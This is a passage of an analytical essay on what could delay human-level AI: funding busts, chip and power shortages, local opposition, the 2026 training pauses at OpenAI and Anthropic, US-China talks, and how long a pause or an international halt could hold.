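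Quiggin expects a similar bust if AI transforms little beyond coding and mathematics. Investors would then lose most of the money they put into data centres, and construction would halt abruptly, though society would keep large benefits. However, coding and mathematics are the two skills most useful for improving AI.

The earlier table gives a rough idea of how long a funding bust would delay human-level AI. Suppose human-level AI needs a thousand times as much effective computing power as today's best model. With budgets tripling and efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year, companies would get there in about three years. If a bust halved their budgets, which then never grew again, they would need a little over six years, a delay of about three. If efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year instead, the delay would be about seven years. It would reach twenty years only if efficiency stopped improving altogether.

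Budgets would probably recover eventually, which would shorten these delays, but a bust would also cut funding for efficiency research, which would lengthen them. The thousandfold target is only an illustration because nobody knows how much computing human-level AI needs. A bust could plausibly delay the field by several years. To argue for a delay of decades, a sceptic has to add another claim, such as that present methods are close to exhausted or that the target is much further away.

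A bust also wouldn't hurt all the companies equally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold its shares. Microsoft still had positive cash flow in the third quarter. A bust would probably leave fewer companies at the frontier, and the survivors could hire researchers and buy used chips cheaply.

### Chips and electricity

Equipment shortages can hold back companies that have the money to spend. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and factory capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multi-year agreements for computer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia evidently thinks it has to reserve memory years ahead. Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late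 in delivering data-centre capacity.

Memory shortages usually end within a few years, once manufacturers have built more factories. A war over Taiwan would be much worse, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and other countries would need years to replace its factories and engineers. Existing chips would keep working, so companies could still improve their methods, but they could add little computing power.

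The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total. It expected their consumption to grow by 15 per cent a year, reaching about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. If consumption doubled every year instead, data centres would use nearly as much electricity in 2030 as the whole world did in 2024. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the biggest single training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor supplies.

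The main difficulty with electricity for data centres is the wait for it, rather than its price. American power plants that started operating in 2023 had typically spent about five years getting permission to connect to the grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and manufacturers of gas turbines have long backlogs. Data centre owners can't easily avoid these delays, but they could pay double for electricity without much difficulty. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $700 million at $80 each. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that building and equipping such a data centre costs at least $50 billion.

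Companies get round these delays by generating power on site, splitting training between several locations or building in countries with spare capacity. Power shortages can hold up a data centre for years and slow the whole industry's growth, but they seem unlikely to stop progress for decades. China has added more generating capacity each year than any other country, so a shortage in the United States might only change which country is ahead.

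Local politics can delay new data centres. Singapore paused approvals from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator has largely refused to connect new data centres around Dublin since about 2022. In the United States, the research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though most were only delayed. During Singapore's pause, developers moved to Malaysia, and local bans elsewhere will probably also shift construction to other places unless many places adopt them together.

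### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but no leading company paused. In 2026, though, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work after security incidents involving their models.

OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported, and paused training of its most capable models in September. It improved its security, restricted internet access and tested its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the second pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its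 riskier training for several weeks, and its share prospectus discloses that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

These pauses show that companies can stop when they have a specific problem to fix, even with a lot of money at stake. They were much too short to affect whether human-level AI arrives this decade or the next.

Dario Amodei called for a longer slowdown on 12 September, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which researchers could use to make AI safer. AI company employees also made their case in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the sceptics who predict slow progress draw different conclusions. He wants to slow AI down because he expects it to become dangerous soon.

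On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. His reading and Amodei's promise are compatible if Anthropic would stop for a model it thought unsafe but otherwise keep up with its competitors.

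### What governments want

The American government opposes a general slowdown. In November President Trump rejected any rules that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, though he said that people must watch it carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some members of Congress disagree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves.

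The United States and China have started to discuss the risks. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November the two countries would exchange methods for testing models before release and warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Bessent later said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their meeting includes this.

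None of these agreements limits how capable a model may be or how much computing power a company may use. Bessent stressed that the two countries would keep competing. The dialogue could later become the basis for such limits, but in its present form it can't delay a singularity.

### Why a pause is different from a technical limit

A physical limit on chip speed applies whatever anyone wants, but a pause lasts only as long as the people involved keep choosing it, and that choice gets harder when a rival carries on. Suppose two equally advanced companies would each prefer that both slow down. If only one does, the other gets its customers and sets the terms for the next generation of AI. Each may therefore keep racing for fear that the other will.

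Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat even a worldwide ban, because the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Noahpinion, which quotes the passage, suggests that sufficiently frightened governments could slow AI down, but not halt it. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a slowdown wouldn't delay it much. Halving the pace from late 2026 would delay an explosion due in 2028 until 2030, and one due in 2032 until 2037.

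Vinge was too confident that competition always pushes a technology forward. American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between the mid-1970s and the 2000s, because of cost, regulation and public opposition. This delayed a technology with obvious economic value by about three decades. But other countries kept building reactors, and American utilities could burn coal and gas instead. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war has no comparable substitute for AI.

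Progress can also continue during a pause. If companies stopped large training runs for two years but kept working on chips and methods, a given budget would then buy about 11 times as much effective computing as at the start, assuming the earlier middle estimates still hold. Companies that restarted with their old budgets would be set back by about one year instead of two. If they had saved the money and restarted with the budgets they would have had without the pause, they might not be set back at all. Some methods only work on large models, so the real delay would be somewhat longer.

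A halt would last only if each side could check that the other had stopped. Governments can detect a data centre that draws a gigawatt, and they could control chips through a small number of suppliers, such as TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They would find it much harder to detect twenty researchers working on a more efficient algorithm.

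### Months, years or decades?

Nobody has measured how long each constraint would hold. The durations in the table are rough judgements based on the cases and calculations above.

| Constraint | How long it could plausibly hold | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause by one company | Weeks to months | A repair, or rivals catching up |
| Shortage of memory or power connections | A few years | New factories, on-site generators, building elsewhere |
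| Financial bust | Two to seven years | Recovery, cheaper chips, better methods |
| Loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Five to ten years | Factories in other countries |
| International halt with inspections | Decades, if governments keep supporting it | A country leaving, or a secret project |

The table leaves out the end of rapid growth in spending because that would be permanent, though it would slow AI rather than stop it. Of these obstacles, only an international halt could last for decades by itself, and no major government has proposed one.

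Such a halt would also get harder to enforce every year. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today. If cheaper chips and better methods cut the cost by a factor of 3.4 each year, it would cost about $2 million after five years, and inspectors would have to look for projects small enough to fit in an ordinary office building. Governments could slow that fall by also restricting research and chip production, but they would then be controlling much of computer science, not just a few companies.
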